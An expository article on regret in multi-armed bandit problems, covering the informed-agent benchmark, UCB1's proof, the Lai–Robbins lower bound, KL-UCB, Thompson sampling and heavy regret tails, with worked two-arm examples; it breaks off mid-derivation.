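# Regret measured against a fully informed agent: the classical analysis and its limits

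## Regret and the fully informed agent it is measured against

In decision theory and the theory of sequential learning, regret is the reward a learner loses by not knowing how rewards are generated. It equals the expected total reward of an imagined agent that knows this from the first round and acts on it, minus the learner's expected total reward. Statisticians and computer scientists use regret to judge algorithms that must learn while they act, and a typical theorem in the field gives an upper bound on an algorithm's regret.

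The simplest setting is the bandit problem. A learner faces several options, called arms. In each round it picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. The number of rounds, T, is called the horizon. Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms* traces the name to the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush, who were studying how animals learn, ran experiments on mice in a T-shaped maze and then on people at a two-lever slot machine. A slot machine is called a "one-armed bandit" because it takes the player's money. William Thompson had already posed the problem in 1933 with medical trials in mind, where a fixed design keeps giving patients a drug even after it looks like the worse one.

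In an example with two arms, the first gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5. Otherwise the reward is 0. Each reward is an independent draw from its arm's fixed distribution, so the first arm's chance of giving a reward of 1 in round 7,000 is still 0.6, regardless of earlier rewards or the learner's earlier choices. Statisticians call such rewards independent and identically distributed, and this is the reward regularity (the rule that generates the rewards) in this example. The gap, Δ, is the best arm's average reward minus another arm's, which here is 0.1.

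### Computing regret

An agent that knows the two averages plays the first arm every time and expects 0.6T. Write μ* for the best arm's average and X₁, …, X_T for the rewards the learner receives. Then

R_T = T·μ* − E[X₁ + … + X_T].

The expectation E covers the luck in the rewards and any randomness in the learner's own choices. A second form of the same quantity does most of the work in practice:

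R_T = Σₐ Δₐ · E[Nₐ(T)],

where Nₐ(T) is the number of times the learner plays arm a, and Δₐ is that arm's gap. Getting from one to the other takes little. In a round where the learner plays arm a, its expected reward falls short of μ* by exactly Δₐ. Add up the shortfalls over all rounds, group the rounds by arm, and the second formula appears. Lattimore and Szepesvári make this decomposition the basis of almost every later proof for bandits of this kind, because it turns a question about reward into a question about counting: how often does the learner play the wrong arm?

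Let T = 10,000. The informed agent has an expected reward of 6,000. A learner that always plays the worse arm has an expected reward of 5,000, so its regret is 1,000, the maximum possible here. A learner that alternates between the arms plays the worse one 5,000 times, and each of those plays adds 0.1 to its regret, for a total of 500. A learner that plays the worse arm only 200 times has a regret of 20.

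These figures are averages over random draws. The informed agent's actual total has a standard deviation of about 49, so a learner with a regret of 20 will quite often finish above 6,000. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, call the quantity defined above "pseudo-regret". They use "expected regret" for a comparison with the best fixed arm in hindsight, which is the arm with the highest total reward on the actual draws. For independent draws they prefer pseudo-regret, because expected regret counts random fluctuations as well as the learner's mistakes.

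Always playing the worse arm and alternating between the arms each lose a constant amount per round on average, so their regret grows in proportion to T. A learner should at least achieve sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than T, so that its average loss per round goes to zero.

A rule can react to evidence and still have high regret. *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952) analyses a rule for choosing between two coins of unknown bias. The rule uses only the last toss, keeping the same coin after heads and switching after tails. If the coins' chances of heads are 0.6 and 0.5, the rule chooses the better coin five ninths of the time in the long run. Its regret over 10,000 rounds is about 444, only slightly better than alternating between the coins.

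A learner that remembers everything can still fail if it plays each arm once and then always chooses the arm with the higher average so far. Lattimore and Szepesvári set this method as an exercise with the same pair of averages. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better arm returns 0 on its first play and the worse arm returns 1. The better arm's average is then 0, and the worse arm's average can never fall to 0, so the learner never plays the better arm again. This outcome alone contributes about 0.2 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 200 to the regret, and the contribution is proportional to T.

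Robbins's solution was to fix in advance two sparse lists of rounds, one for each arm. The learner plays the listed arm on those rounds regardless of the evidence, and in every other round it plays the arm with the higher average reward so far. If the lists are the square numbers and the square numbers plus one, the learner is forced to play the worse arm about 100 times in 10,000 rounds, which adds about 10 to its regret. It also loses reward when the observed averages rank the arms wrongly, but this becomes rare, and Robbins showed that the loss per round goes to zero for any two arms whose mean rewards exist.

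### What the informed agent knows, and what it may do

The fully informed agent knows each arm's average payoff but not the individual draws. Suppose instead that an agent could foresee the draws, which are independent across arms and rounds. At least one arm pays in 80% of rounds, so this agent would collect 8,000 on average. A learner that played the better arm in every round would still fall 2,000 short. Nobody can learn to foresee independent draws, so this shortfall would reflect chance rather than a failure to learn.

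Regret depends on which policies the informed agent may use as well as on what it knows. *Should Have Known Better* (Recht, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which one player fixes a sequence of reds and blues in advance and the other guesses a colour each round, scoring a point for each correct guess. Over 10,000 rounds, an agent that knows the sequence and may guess freely scores 10,000, while random guessing scores about 5,000. If the agent must name one colour for all rounds and the sequence is half red and half blue, it scores only 5,000, even though it still knows the whole sequence. The random guesser then has no regret, although its guessing has not improved.

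Recht finds this set-up confusing however often he explains it, and he is right that it can make a learner look better than it is. In the two-arm example, though, restricting the informed agent to a single arm is harmless. No policy has an expected reward above 0.6 in any round, so none does better on average than always playing the first arm. When the arms' average rewards change over time, the best fixed arm is no longer the best policy, and any definition of regret must then state which policies the informed agent may use.

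The difficulty of the learner's task also depends on what it knows before it begins. It may know that one arm has an average reward of 0.6 and the other 0.5, but not which is which. Every reward from either arm is then evidence about both. Or it may know only that each reward is 0 or 1, and must estimate each average separately. The informed agent expects a total reward of 6,000 in both cases, but the learner's task is much harder in the second. Lattimore and Szepesvári call the set of possibilities open to the learner the environment class, where an environment is one particular reward regularity. Every guarantee of low regret holds only for the environments in a specified class.

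### Acting optimally from the start

The definition has the informed agent act well from round one. In the two-arm example, starting that early does not affect its advantage over the learner in later rounds. The learner's plays leave later rewards unchanged, so an informed agent that took over in round 5,000 would find both arms as they were in round 1 and would do as well from then on as one that had played from the start. Regret therefore splits into a sum of separate losses, one per round. Lattimore and Szepesvári assume throughout their treatment of bandits that today's decision does not affect tomorrow's choices and rewards.

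Now suppose the first play of the second arm permanently lowers the first arm's average from 0.6 to 0.3. A cautious learner tries each arm once, eventually notices that the second arm is now better, and stays with it. It does almost as well as an informed agent that starts from the same position after round two. But an informed agent acting from the start would never play the second arm, and would earn 0.6 per round instead of 0.5. The learner loses about 1,000 relative to that agent over 10,000 rounds, nearly all of it because of one play.

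So there are two comparisons, and they can differ by as much as total failure differs from success. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point to the same ambiguity when an opponent sets the rewards in response to the player's past choices. Adding up one arm's rewards from the game as it was played does not give the total the player would have received by always choosing that arm, because the opponent would then have set different rewards. The version of regret that accounts for this difference is called policy regret.

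### One environment, the worst one, or an average

The regret computed so far is for one policy in one environment, which is not enough to rank policies. The policy "always play the first arm" has zero regret when the first arm is the better one, even though it learns nothing.

One remedy is worst-case regret, the largest regret the policy suffers in any environment of a given class. The smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve is the minimax regret of the class. Another remedy is Bayesian regret, the policy's average regret under a prior, which is a probability distribution over the environments. The figures below are for 10,000 rounds, with a class containing only the example and its mirror image and a prior that gives each a probability of one half.

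| Policy | First arm is better | Second arm is better | Worst case | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always play the first arm | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Alternate | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Keep the arm after a 1, switch after a 0 | about 444 | about 444 | about 444 | about 444 |

Alternating between the arms and always playing the first arm have the same Bayesian regret, but their worst-case regrets are far apart. Regret depends as much on the class of problems considered as on the criterion. If the two averages can be anything between 0 and 1, the worst-case regret over 10,000 plays is 10,000 for always playing the first arm and 5,000 for alternating. For the rule that switches arms after a failure, Robbins found that the worst pair of averages is 0 and about 0.586, where the long-run loss is 17.2 cents per one-dollar toss, or roughly 1,720 over the same horizon.

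Sublinear regret in every environment does not determine the worst-case regret at a given horizon T, because the worst environment changes with T. If two arms' mean rewards differ by only 0.0001, choosing the worse arm adds at most 1 unit of regret per 10,000 rounds, while a gap of 0.5 is large enough to detect quickly. The gaps that cause the most regret lie in between, near 1/√T, where telling the arms apart takes a good part of the horizon. Worst-case regret therefore grows at least like √T for the usual classes of environments, even for methods whose regret in each fixed environment grows only logarithmically.

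### The best agent that does not know

All of these quantities compare the learner with the informed agent, which it can match only by luck or by being told the answer. The best agent that lacks the knowledge seems a fairer standard. Given a prior and a horizon, this is the Bayes-optimal agent, whose policy has the highest expected reward averaged over the prior. That policy also has the lowest Bayesian regret, because the informed agent's average reward under the prior does not depend on what the learner does.

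The Bayes-optimal agent still has positive regret. In the earlier two-member class, with even odds and two rounds, the informed agent expects a total reward of 1.2. The Bayes-optimal agent has no evidence about which arm is better in round one, so it expects 0.55. If its arm gives a reward, the probability that this is the better arm rises to 6/11, so it stays. If not, the probability falls to 4/9, so it switches. Its expected reward in round two is therefore 0.555. Its expected total is 1.105 and its regret is 0.095, the lowest any learner could achieve here.

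Regret against the informed agent thus combines the loss caused by ignorance, which affects every learner, with the loss caused by the learner's own errors. We can't tell whether a regret of 20 is excellent or poor without knowing how much the best uninformed agent would have lost.

The Bayes-optimal agent has two drawbacks as a general standard. It depends on the prior, so two people with different priors would be measuring against different agents, whereas the informed agent depends only on the environment. It can also be hard to compute. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe the problem as essentially computational. Each new reward updates the probabilities, and dynamic programming finds the best plan by working backwards from the last round. In 1979 John Gittins found an efficient solution for independent arms when later rewards are discounted at a constant rate. Over long horizons, the choice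 of standard can matter less. Lai's *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* gives fairly simple rules that are asymptotically optimal both on average over a prior and in fixed environments.

### From Savage to Lai and Robbins

The comparison with an informed agent came into statistics through the theory of single decisions. Leonard Savage set it out in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) and at greater length in *Foundations of Statistics* (later edition, 1972). He defined the loss of an act as the income a person could have had by acting with certain knowledge of the true state, minus the income the act brings. Some colleagues already called this "regret", but Savage avoided the word because he found it "charged with emotion" and because it suggests that the person eventually learns what the loss was.

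Subtracting the informed agent's income removes the part of income that no decision could change. In one of Savage's examples, a player pays a tax or receives a bonus that depends only on the state of the world, so neither affects the loss. This subtraction is nearly indispensable for bandits. If both arms might yield no reward, every policy has a worst-case reward of zero, so worst-case regret can distinguish good policies from bad ones when worst-case reward cannot.

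The minimax rule recommends the act whose largest possible loss is smallest. Savage did not think it could be defended in general. Someone following the rule would flip a coin when offered an even-money bet on whether car engines of the then-current type would be obsolete by 1970, although almost anyone at the time would have gladly bet that they would not be. He found the rule tolerable where the minimax loss is small, and thought this happens often because observations cost little compared with the stakes. This defence suits bandit problems rather well, because the minimax loss per round becomes small over a long horizon.

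Robbins extended the comparison to repeated choice in a lecture in November 1951. He measured the loss per toss "due to ignorance of the true state of affairs", though he did not call it regret. He sought the rule with the smallest worst-case loss but did not find it. Lai and Siegmund (2018), in *Herbert Robbins*, report that his scheme of compulsory plays became the prototype for a class of methods in control engineering.

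The scheme did not specify how often to make the compulsory plays, and the best schedule depends on the averages, which the learner does not know. *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) instead gives rules for setting the schedule from the data. The paper does use the term "regret", and expresses it as the sum over arms of each arm's gap times its expected number of plays. Its rules give each arm an optimistic estimate, called an upper confidence bound (UCB), and keep regret on the order of log T.

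## How low regret is proved when rewards are independent draws

A learner loses reward only by playing worse arms, so a proof of low regret has to show that the learner rarely plays them. Lai and Robbins gave such a proof in 1985, but their indices are generally hard to compute and their guarantee holds only as the horizon goes to infinity. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) gives a one-line rule and proves a guarantee for it at every horizon.

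### The UCB1 rule

Their rule, UCB1, first plays every arm once. After t rounds it gives each arm the index

average reward from the arm so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the learner has played that arm, and it plays the arm with the highest index next. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. After 10,000 rounds an arm with 100 plays has a bonus of 0.43, and an arm with 5,000 plays has a bonus of 0.06. A neglected arm's bonus creeps upward as ln t grows, so UCB1 always returns to it eventually. The rule that simply follows the higher average lacks this property, which is why one unlucky first play could ruin it.

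For rewards between 0 and 1, Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1's expected number of plays of a worse arm satisfies

E[Nₐ(T)] ≤ 8 ln T / Δ² + 1 + π²/3.

In the example with averages 0.6 and 0.5, at T = 10,000, this bound comes to about 7,373 plays of the worse arm and a regret of at most 737, which is worse than the regret of 500 from alternating between the arms. The bound becomes useful at longer horizons. Over a million rounds, it limits regret to about 1,106, while alternating gives a regret of 50,000.

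### The proof, line by line

Suppose UCB1 plays the worse arm in some round. Its index was then at least as high as the better arm's, and at least one of these statements must be true:

- The better arm's observed average is too low by at least its bonus.
- The worse arm's observed average is too high by at least its bonus.
- The worse arm has had fewer than 8 ln T / Δ² plays.

To see why, suppose all three are false. After at least 8 ln T / Δ² plays, the worse arm's bonus is at most Δ/2. Its observed average is less than μₐ plus the bonus, so its index is less than μₐ + Δ, which equals μ*. The better arm's observed average falls short of μ* by less than its bonus, so its index exceeds μ*, and UCB1 would have played the better arm. In the example, after 7,369 plays the worse arm's bonus is at most 0.05, so its index is below 0.6 and the better arm's is above 0.6.

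This comparison is the step that relies on each arm's expected reward staying constant over time. It uses 0.6 both as the value estimated from the better arm's past rewards and as the expected reward of its next play. If that arm's expected reward dropped to 0.4 in round 5,000, a high index based on earlier rewards would be no reason to play it.

What remains is to show that large errors in the observed averages are rare. Take s rewards from one arm, and let D be the sum of their deviations from the arm's true average μ. The observed average is too high by at least c exactly when D ≥ sc. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality (a positive random quantity rarely exceeds its mean by a large factor) gives

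P(D ≥ sc) ≤ e^(−λsc) · E[e^(λD)].

The proof uses independence in the next step, where the expectation of e^(λD) splits into a product of s factors, one for each reward. Without independence or a similar property, we may not learn more about an arm by playing it more. For example, if an arm repeated its first reward forever, its observed average would still be 0 or 1 after 5,000 plays.

The line after that uses bounded noise. For a reward between 0 and 1, each factor is at most e^(λ²/8), a fact known as Hoeffding's lemma. Setting λ = 4c then gives

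P(D ≥ sc) ≤ e^(−2sc²),

and the same bound holds for an average that is too low. If rewards ranged from 0 to 10, the exponent would be a hundred times smaller.

Substituting UCB1's bonus for c makes the exponent −4 ln t, so an error that large has probability at most t⁻⁴. But s is itself random, because the learner decides how often to play an arm after seeing its rewards. Auer and colleagues therefore add up the error probabilities over every possible pair of play counts for the two arms. There are fewer than t² pairs, and each allows two errors, so the total for round t is at most 2/t². The sum over all rounds is at most π²/3, or about 3.3, however many rounds there are. Misleading averages thus account for only a few plays of the worse arm, and almost the whole bound comes from the 8 ln T / Δ² plays needed to shrink the bonus.

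The argument doesn't need full independence. Auer and colleagues point out that rewards from different arms may depend on one another. Rewards from one arm may also depend on that arm's earlier rewards, provided that the expected value of the next reward, given the earlier ones, is always μ. The proof can then build up the product one reward at a time.

### Other ways to keep exploring

A cruder method, called ε-greedy, plays a random arm in a fixed share of rounds and the arm with the higher average in the rest. If the share is 10%, the random plays alone pick the worse arm in 5% of rounds. This adds 50 to the regret over 10,000 rounds, which is respectable, but 5,000 over a million. Auer and colleagues proved that the regret becomes logarithmic if the share in round t shrinks in proportion to 1/t. But the learner must know a lower bound on the gap in advance to use their schedule.

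They also compared the methods in simulations of 100,000 plays on seven problems. A well-tuned ε-greedy rule was almost always the best, but its performance deteriorated fast when it was badly tuned. A version of UCB1 that estimates each arm's variance beat plain UCB1 in nearly every experiment, although they could not prove a regret bound for it.

Many later methods keep UCB1's optimism and change the estimate or the bonus. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (Krishnamurthy, December 2025) gives a theorem that covers a family of them, including methods that estimate variances and methods that assume rewards are linear in known features of the arms. The theorem's only probabilistic condition is that, with high probability, each arm's estimate stays within a stated radius of the true average for every number of plays up to T. The radius must shrink roughly like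 √(ln T / m) after m plays.

The next step involves no probability. A worse arm's radius eventually falls below a quarter of its gap, and from then on the algorithm can play that arm only if some estimate is off by more than its radius. Krishnamurthy limits the probability of any such error, across all arms and rounds, to at most 1/T. Even if the algorithm then plays the worse arm in all T rounds, this adds at most one play in expectation.

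The printed proof assumes that the better arm's estimate is also within a quarter of the gap, which may be false when that arm has had few plays. An argument from UCB1's own proof fixes this. As long as the estimate stays within its radius, the better arm's index is at least its true average, however few plays it has had. The theorem explains why so many methods share a logarithmic rate, but its constants are large. With UCB1's bonus, shrinking the radius to a quarter of the gap takes 32 ln T / Δ² plays, about 29,500 in the example, which is nearly three times the horizon. Krishnamurthy also excludes worst-case bounds and rewards chosen by an opponent.

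### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

An upper bound of 737 doesn't show how much of the loss is unavoidable. Determining that requires excluding algorithms that do well by luck, such as one that always plays the first arm. An algorithm is consistent on a class of problems if, for every problem in the class and every α > 0, its expected number of plays of each worse arm grows more slowly than T^α. UCB1 is consistent because ln T grows more slowly than any positive power of T.

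The unavoidable loss depends on how fast rewards reveal which of two hypotheses is true. Suppose an arm pays 1 with probability p and someone proposes q instead. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

is the average amount by which one reward raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of p. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6 it is 0.0204. Roughly 49 plays are needed to multiply the odds by e, or 2.7.

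Lai and Robbins proved their bound with a technique called change of measure, which compares two versions of the problem. In the actual version, the two arms have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. The altered version differs only in that the second arm gives a reward with probability just above 0.6, which makes it the better arm.

Suppose that in the actual world a consistent algorithm plays the second arm about n times in T rounds. A typical history of its choices and rewards is about e^(−n·kl) times as likely in the altered world as in the actual one. Only the n rewards from the second arm contribute to this factor, because the first arm's rewards are equally likely in both worlds and the algorithm responds to a given history in the same way in both.

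So with probability of about e^(−n·kl), the algorithm in the altered world sees rewards that look like those of the actual world. It then plays the first arm almost T times, although that arm is now the worse one. This makes its expected number of wrong plays at least about T·e^(−n·kl). Consistency requires that number to stay below T^α for large T, which rearranges to

n ≥ (1 − α) ln T / kl.

Because we can make α arbitrarily small and the altered probability arbitrarily close to 0.6, the algorithm must in the long run play the worse arm about ln T / kl(0.5, 0.6) times. An algorithm that stopped playing the second arm after 200 plays, whatever the horizon, would choose wrongly in the altered world with probability about 0.017, so its regret there would grow in proportion to T.

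Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, made this argument rigorous in a few lines. Let Z be the fraction of rounds in which the algorithm plays the second arm. Their inequality is

E[N(T)] · kl ≥ kl(E[Z], E′[Z]),

where N(T) counts plays of the second arm, E is an expectation in the actual world and E′ one in the altered world. The left side is the total information that the rewards carry about which world is the actual one. The right side measures how differently the algorithm behaves in the two worlds, and no algorithm can behave more differently than its information allows. For a consistent algorithm, Z is close to 0 in the actual world and close to 1 in the altered one, which makes the right side grow like ln T.

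For the example at T = 10,000, the formula gives 9.21 / 0.0204, or about 451 plays of the worse arm, and a regret of about 45. UCB1's upper bound is sixteen times larger, mostly because its bonus is larger than necessary and the proof is rough. Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, showed that a smaller bonus, close to √(ln t / (2n)), reduces the leading term from 8 ln T / Δ² to ln T / (2Δ²). In the example, the reduced term is 461 plays, before lower-order terms.

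The theorem concerns the limit of long horizons, so regret at T = 10,000 can fall below 451. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz ran Thompson sampling on six arms with averages between 0.005 and 0.05, and its regret stayed below the Lai–Robbins curve unless the horizon was extremely long. They describe three phases. Regret grows almost in proportion to T while the learner cannot tell the arms apart, goes through a transition as differences become visible, and finally grows logarithmically. Their proof that the early phase exists covers very little of the example. It guarantees that a learner that does at least as well as random choice plays the worse arm in at least a quarter of rounds, but only for horizons of up to six rounds.

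### The worst gap

The logarithmic bounds contain 1/Δ, so they grow without limit as the arms' mean rewards get closer, but actual regret is never more than ΔT. The table compares the two bounds at T = 10,000, using the leading term of the better-tuned UCB's logarithmic bound.

| Gap Δ | Largest possible regret, ΔT | ln T / (2Δ) | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 46 | 46 |
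| 0.02 | 200 | 230 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 461 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 4,605 | 10 |

The last column peaks at a gap of about 0.021, where both limits are near 215. As the horizon T grows, the gap at the peak shrinks like √(ln T / T) and the regret there grows like √(T ln T). For K arms, the same reasoning gives UCB a worst-case regret of order √(KT ln T).

No algorithm can do much better. With K arms, some arm gets no more than about T/K plays, which is too few to reliably detect a gap of order √(K/T). An algorithm that misses such a gap for most of the horizon has regret of about T·√(K/T) = √(KT). Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz give an explicit version for rewards between 0 and 1: for any horizon of at least K rounds, every algorithm has regret of at least √(KT)/20 on some problem. For two arms and 10,000 rounds that is only 7, so the constant is weak, although the √(KT) rate is correct. Bubeck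 and Cesa-Bianchi report that MOSS, a modified UCB, removes the extra logarithm and has worst-case regret of order √(KT).

The ln T and √T rates are compatible because the worst gap Δ shrinks as the horizon T grows. Bubeck's lecture notes *Bandit theory, part I* give a two-arm lower bound of roughly ln(TΔ²)/Δ, which yields both rates. If Δ is fixed, the bound grows like ln T. If Δ is a suitable constant divided by √T, the logarithm is constant and the bound grows like √T.

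### KL-UCB and Thompson sampling

KL-UCB attains the Lai–Robbins constant by building the divergence into the index. After t rounds, an arm with n plays and an observed average of m gets as its index the largest q for which

n · kl(m, q) ≤ ln t + c ln ln t.

An arm's index is the highest average that is still plausible enough given the arm's rewards. In the example, suppose the worse arm's observed average has settled at 0.5. If c = 0, its index stays above 0.6 until n · 0.0204 exceeds ln t, which at t = 10,000 happens after 451 plays. The algorithm therefore stops playing the worse arm after about the minimum number of plays that the lower bound requires.

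Garivier and Cappé proved the result with c = 3 and recommend c = 0 in practice. The extra term does not change the limiting constant, but it makes a large difference at moderate horizons. With c = 3, the same calculation gives 778 plays.

Replacing kl(m, q) with 2(m − q)² gives the index of the better-tuned UCB. The divergence is never smaller than this expression, and the two are almost equal for averages near one half, so KL-UCB gains little in the example. For averages of 0.02 and 0.01, the divergence is about sixteen times larger. At T = 10,000, KL-UCB then needs about 2,950 plays to set the worse arm aside, while UCB needs about 46,000, which is more than the horizon allows. KL-UCB's guarantee holds for any rewards between 0 and 1, because rewards of exactly 0 or 1 are the noisiest possible for a given average. *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation*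 (Cappé, Garivier, Maillard and colleagues, 2012) extended the method to one-parameter exponential families and to rewards with finitely many possible values.

Thompson sampling attains the same constant without computing a confidence bound. The learner starts with a uniform prior on each arm's average. After S rewards of 1 in n plays of an arm, its posterior for that arm's average is a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S + 1. In each round it draws one value from each arm's posterior and plays the arm with the highest value. It therefore plays each arm with the posterior probability that the arm is best.

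Thompson proposed this method in 1933, but no one proved it asymptotically optimal until Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012) did so for rewards of 0 or 1 in *Thompson Sampling*. Their bound on the regret is slightly more than Σₐ Δₐ(ln T + ln ln T)/kl(μₐ, μ*), plus a constant that depends on the problem. In the example, the leading part is about 56.

The proof for UCB1 does not carry over to Thompson sampling because it requires the better arm's index to exceed its true average nearly always. A posterior draw falls below the true average about half the time, even after thousands of plays. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore compare the draw with a lower threshold, the true average minus a confidence width. This works only if the better arm has been played enough to make its posterior narrow, and most of their proof is devoted to showing that it has. During a long run of plays of the worse arm,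 that arm's posterior becomes narrow and its draws stay close to 0.5. The better arm's posterior does not change during the run, so each round gives it another chance of a draw high enough to end the run.

*Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) proves that Thompson sampling's worst-case regret is at most of order √(KT ln T), the same bound as for UCB. These bounds are all on expected regret, which averages over many ordinary runs and a few very bad ones.

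### What prior knowledge changes

The Lai–Robbins argument needs an altered world that the learner cannot rule out in advance. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, studied learners that can rule it out. Suppose the learner knows that the best average is 0.6 and the gap is 0.1, but not which of the two arms is better. This rules out a world in which one arm averages 0.6 and the other slightly more, so rewards averaging near 0.6 from one arm are enough to identify it as the best.

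The rule for this case uses the midpoint, 0.55. After one play of each arm, the learner plays the arm with the higher observed average if that average exceeds 0.55. If neither does, it plays both arms once and checks again. After its first play, the worse arm can be chosen only when its observed average is above 0.55 or the better arm's is below it. The probability of either error shrinks exponentially with the number of plays, so the expected number of errors is finite even over an infinite horizon.

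The resulting bound is Δ + 16/Δ, or about 160 in the example, however long the learner plays. Bubeck and colleagues allow noisier rewards than the example has, so repeating their calculation with the inequality from the UCB1 proof gives a smaller bound of Δ + 4/Δ, about 40. They also show that a regret of order 1/Δ is unavoidable even with this knowledge.

The learner can manage with less. If it knows the best average and only a lower bound ε on the gap, a randomised version of the rule keeps the regret below

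Σₐ [Δₐ + (32/Δₐ) ln(5/ε)],

where the sum runs over the worse arms. With ε = 0.05 this is about 1,474 in the example, which is useless at T = 10,000, where the regret cannot exceed 1,000. UCB1's bound passes the same figure only after about 100 million rounds. What the knowledge buys here is a limit on the loss over a very long future.

If the learner knows the gap Δ but not the best average, its regret still grows logarithmically, because it has to keep checking whether an arm that seems to average 0.5 really averages 0.7. Knowing only the best average allows bounded regret, but the bound must grow faster than 1/Δ as the gap shrinks.

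### Whether the informed agent is a fair standard

Without such knowledge, the learner's total loss relative to the informed agent keeps growing, but its average loss per round approaches zero. In the example, the average loss at the Lai–Robbins rate is 0.0045 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.00007 over a million. The standard would still be unfair if specially designed algorithms came this close but a rational agent with ordinary beliefs did not.

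*Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (Fudenberg and He, November 2026) considers an agent that follows the Bayes-optimal policy for its prior and discounts a reward t rounds ahead by a factor of βᵗ. The agent's effective horizon is H = 1/(1 − β) rounds, so a more patient agent, with β closer to 1, has a longer horizon.

A simple argument proves part of the result. The agent could try each arm about H^(2/3) times and then stay with the one that has the higher average. It loses at most on the order of H^(2/3) during the trials. Afterward, it loses about H^(−1/3) per round from errors in the averages, or about H^(2/3) over H rounds. The Bayes-optimal policy does at least as well on average over the prior, so its average loss per round is at most of order H^(−1/3) and vanishes as patience grows.

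The loss averaged over the prior can be small even if the agent loses a lot in problems it thought unlikely. Fudenberg and He prove the stronger result that the loss per round goes to zero uniformly over all possible true averages of the arms. They assume that the ratio of the prior's density to that of a product of independent Dirichlet distributions stays between two positive constants. Dirichlet distributions generalise the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. The uniform prior used in Thompson sampling satisfies this condition.

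A patient agent with such a prior therefore loses almost nothing per round through ignorance, so if a learner keeps losing a fixed amount per round, its method is at fault. The same isn't true of an impatient agent, because even an optimal policy can settle on the worse arm with positive probability when the discount factor is fixed, a 1974 result by Michael Rothschild that Fudenberg and He cite.

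Patience does not help under every prior. In one example, arm A always gives a reward of 1/2 and arm B always gives 1. The agent assigns 90% probability to the hypothesis that A always gives 1/2 and B always gives 0, and spreads the other 10% over all possibilities. Any reward from A other than 1/2 would refute this hypothesis, so the agent prefers to wait for one before trying B. No such reward ever comes, and each further 1/2 makes the agent more confident that B always gives 0. Every Bayes-optimal policy plays A forever and loses 1/2 per round, however patient the agent is. The example depends on the agent believing that the arms are related. If it had regarded them as independent, it would have learned nothing about B from A's rewards and would have had no reason to wait.

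## Rewards noisier or more correlated than the algorithm assumes

Regret is the average loss over runs, where a run's loss is the number of times it plays the worse arm multiplied by the gap. A regret of 46 therefore puts no limit on what one unlucky run can lose. Fan and Glynn worked out how often large losses occur when an algorithm attains the Lai–Robbins bound in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (2021, published in *Operations Research* in 2025). Such losses are rare, but much more common than a regret of order ln T might suggest. The reason they are not rarer also explains why these algorithms cope badly with noise they were not designed for.

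### The 1/x tail

The main theorem applies to algorithms that attain the Lai–Robbins bound in every environment of a family that meets a certain condition. The probability that such an algorithm plays the second-best arm more than x times falls only about as fast as 1/x, for x between a small power of T and nearly T. More precisely, the logarithm of this probability divided by ln x tends to −1, a limit called the tail exponent, so the probability may differ from 1/x by constant or logarithmic factors.

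If expected regret is of order ln T, Markov's inequality limits the probability of losing a fixed fraction of T to order ln T / T. The algorithms with the lowest expected regret come close to this limit, so the tail of their regret distribution is nearly as heavy as it can be.

In an example, the arms' averages are still 0.6 and 0.5, but each reward is its arm's average plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, about the noise of 0/1 rewards. A well-tuned algorithm then plays the worse arm about 460 times in 10,000 rounds, for a regret of 46. A typical run's loss is within about 21 of that figure, according to a central limit theorem from related work by Fan and Glynn. But about one run in 10,000 loses close to 1,000. Because of these runs, the variance of the loss grows at least roughly in proportion to T, while the spread of typical runs grows only like √(ln T).

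The theorem's condition is called discrimination equivalence. Let d(z, m) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the members of the family with averages z and m. For any two averages m₁ > m₂, the ratio

d(z, m₁) / d(z, m₂)

must come arbitrarily close to 1 for some choices of z below m₂. With normal rewards of known variance the ratio is ((m₁ − z)/(m₂ − z))², which tends to 1 as z goes to minus infinity, so the condition holds. It also holds for many continuous families with a lowest possible reward.

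It fails when the lowest reward has positive probability, as with 0/1 rewards. In that case the ratio never falls below ln(1 − m₁)/ln(1 − m₂), which is 1.32 for averages of 0.6 and 0.5. Fan and Glynn proved that KL-UCB's tail exponent is then −1.32. This tail is lighter but still a power of x, and it gets heavier as the arms' averages get closer. For averages of 0.51 and 0.5, the exponent is −1.03. They simulated 0/1 arms with averages of 0.5 and 0.4 for 5,000 rounds, eight million times, and the results agreed with the predicted exponent of −1.36.

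### A bad start for the better arm

The proof uses the change of measure from the Lai–Robbins bound, but it alters the better arm instead of the worse one. Imagine a world in which the first arm's average is some z below 0.5. An algorithm that attains the bound would soon give up on that arm, playing it only about ln T / d(z, 0.5) times in T rounds. In the actual world, where the arm's average is 0.6, the probability that this many rewards look like draws from the altered arm is about

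exp(−ln T · d(z, 0.6)/d(z, 0.5)) = T^(−d(z, 0.6)/d(z, 0.5)).

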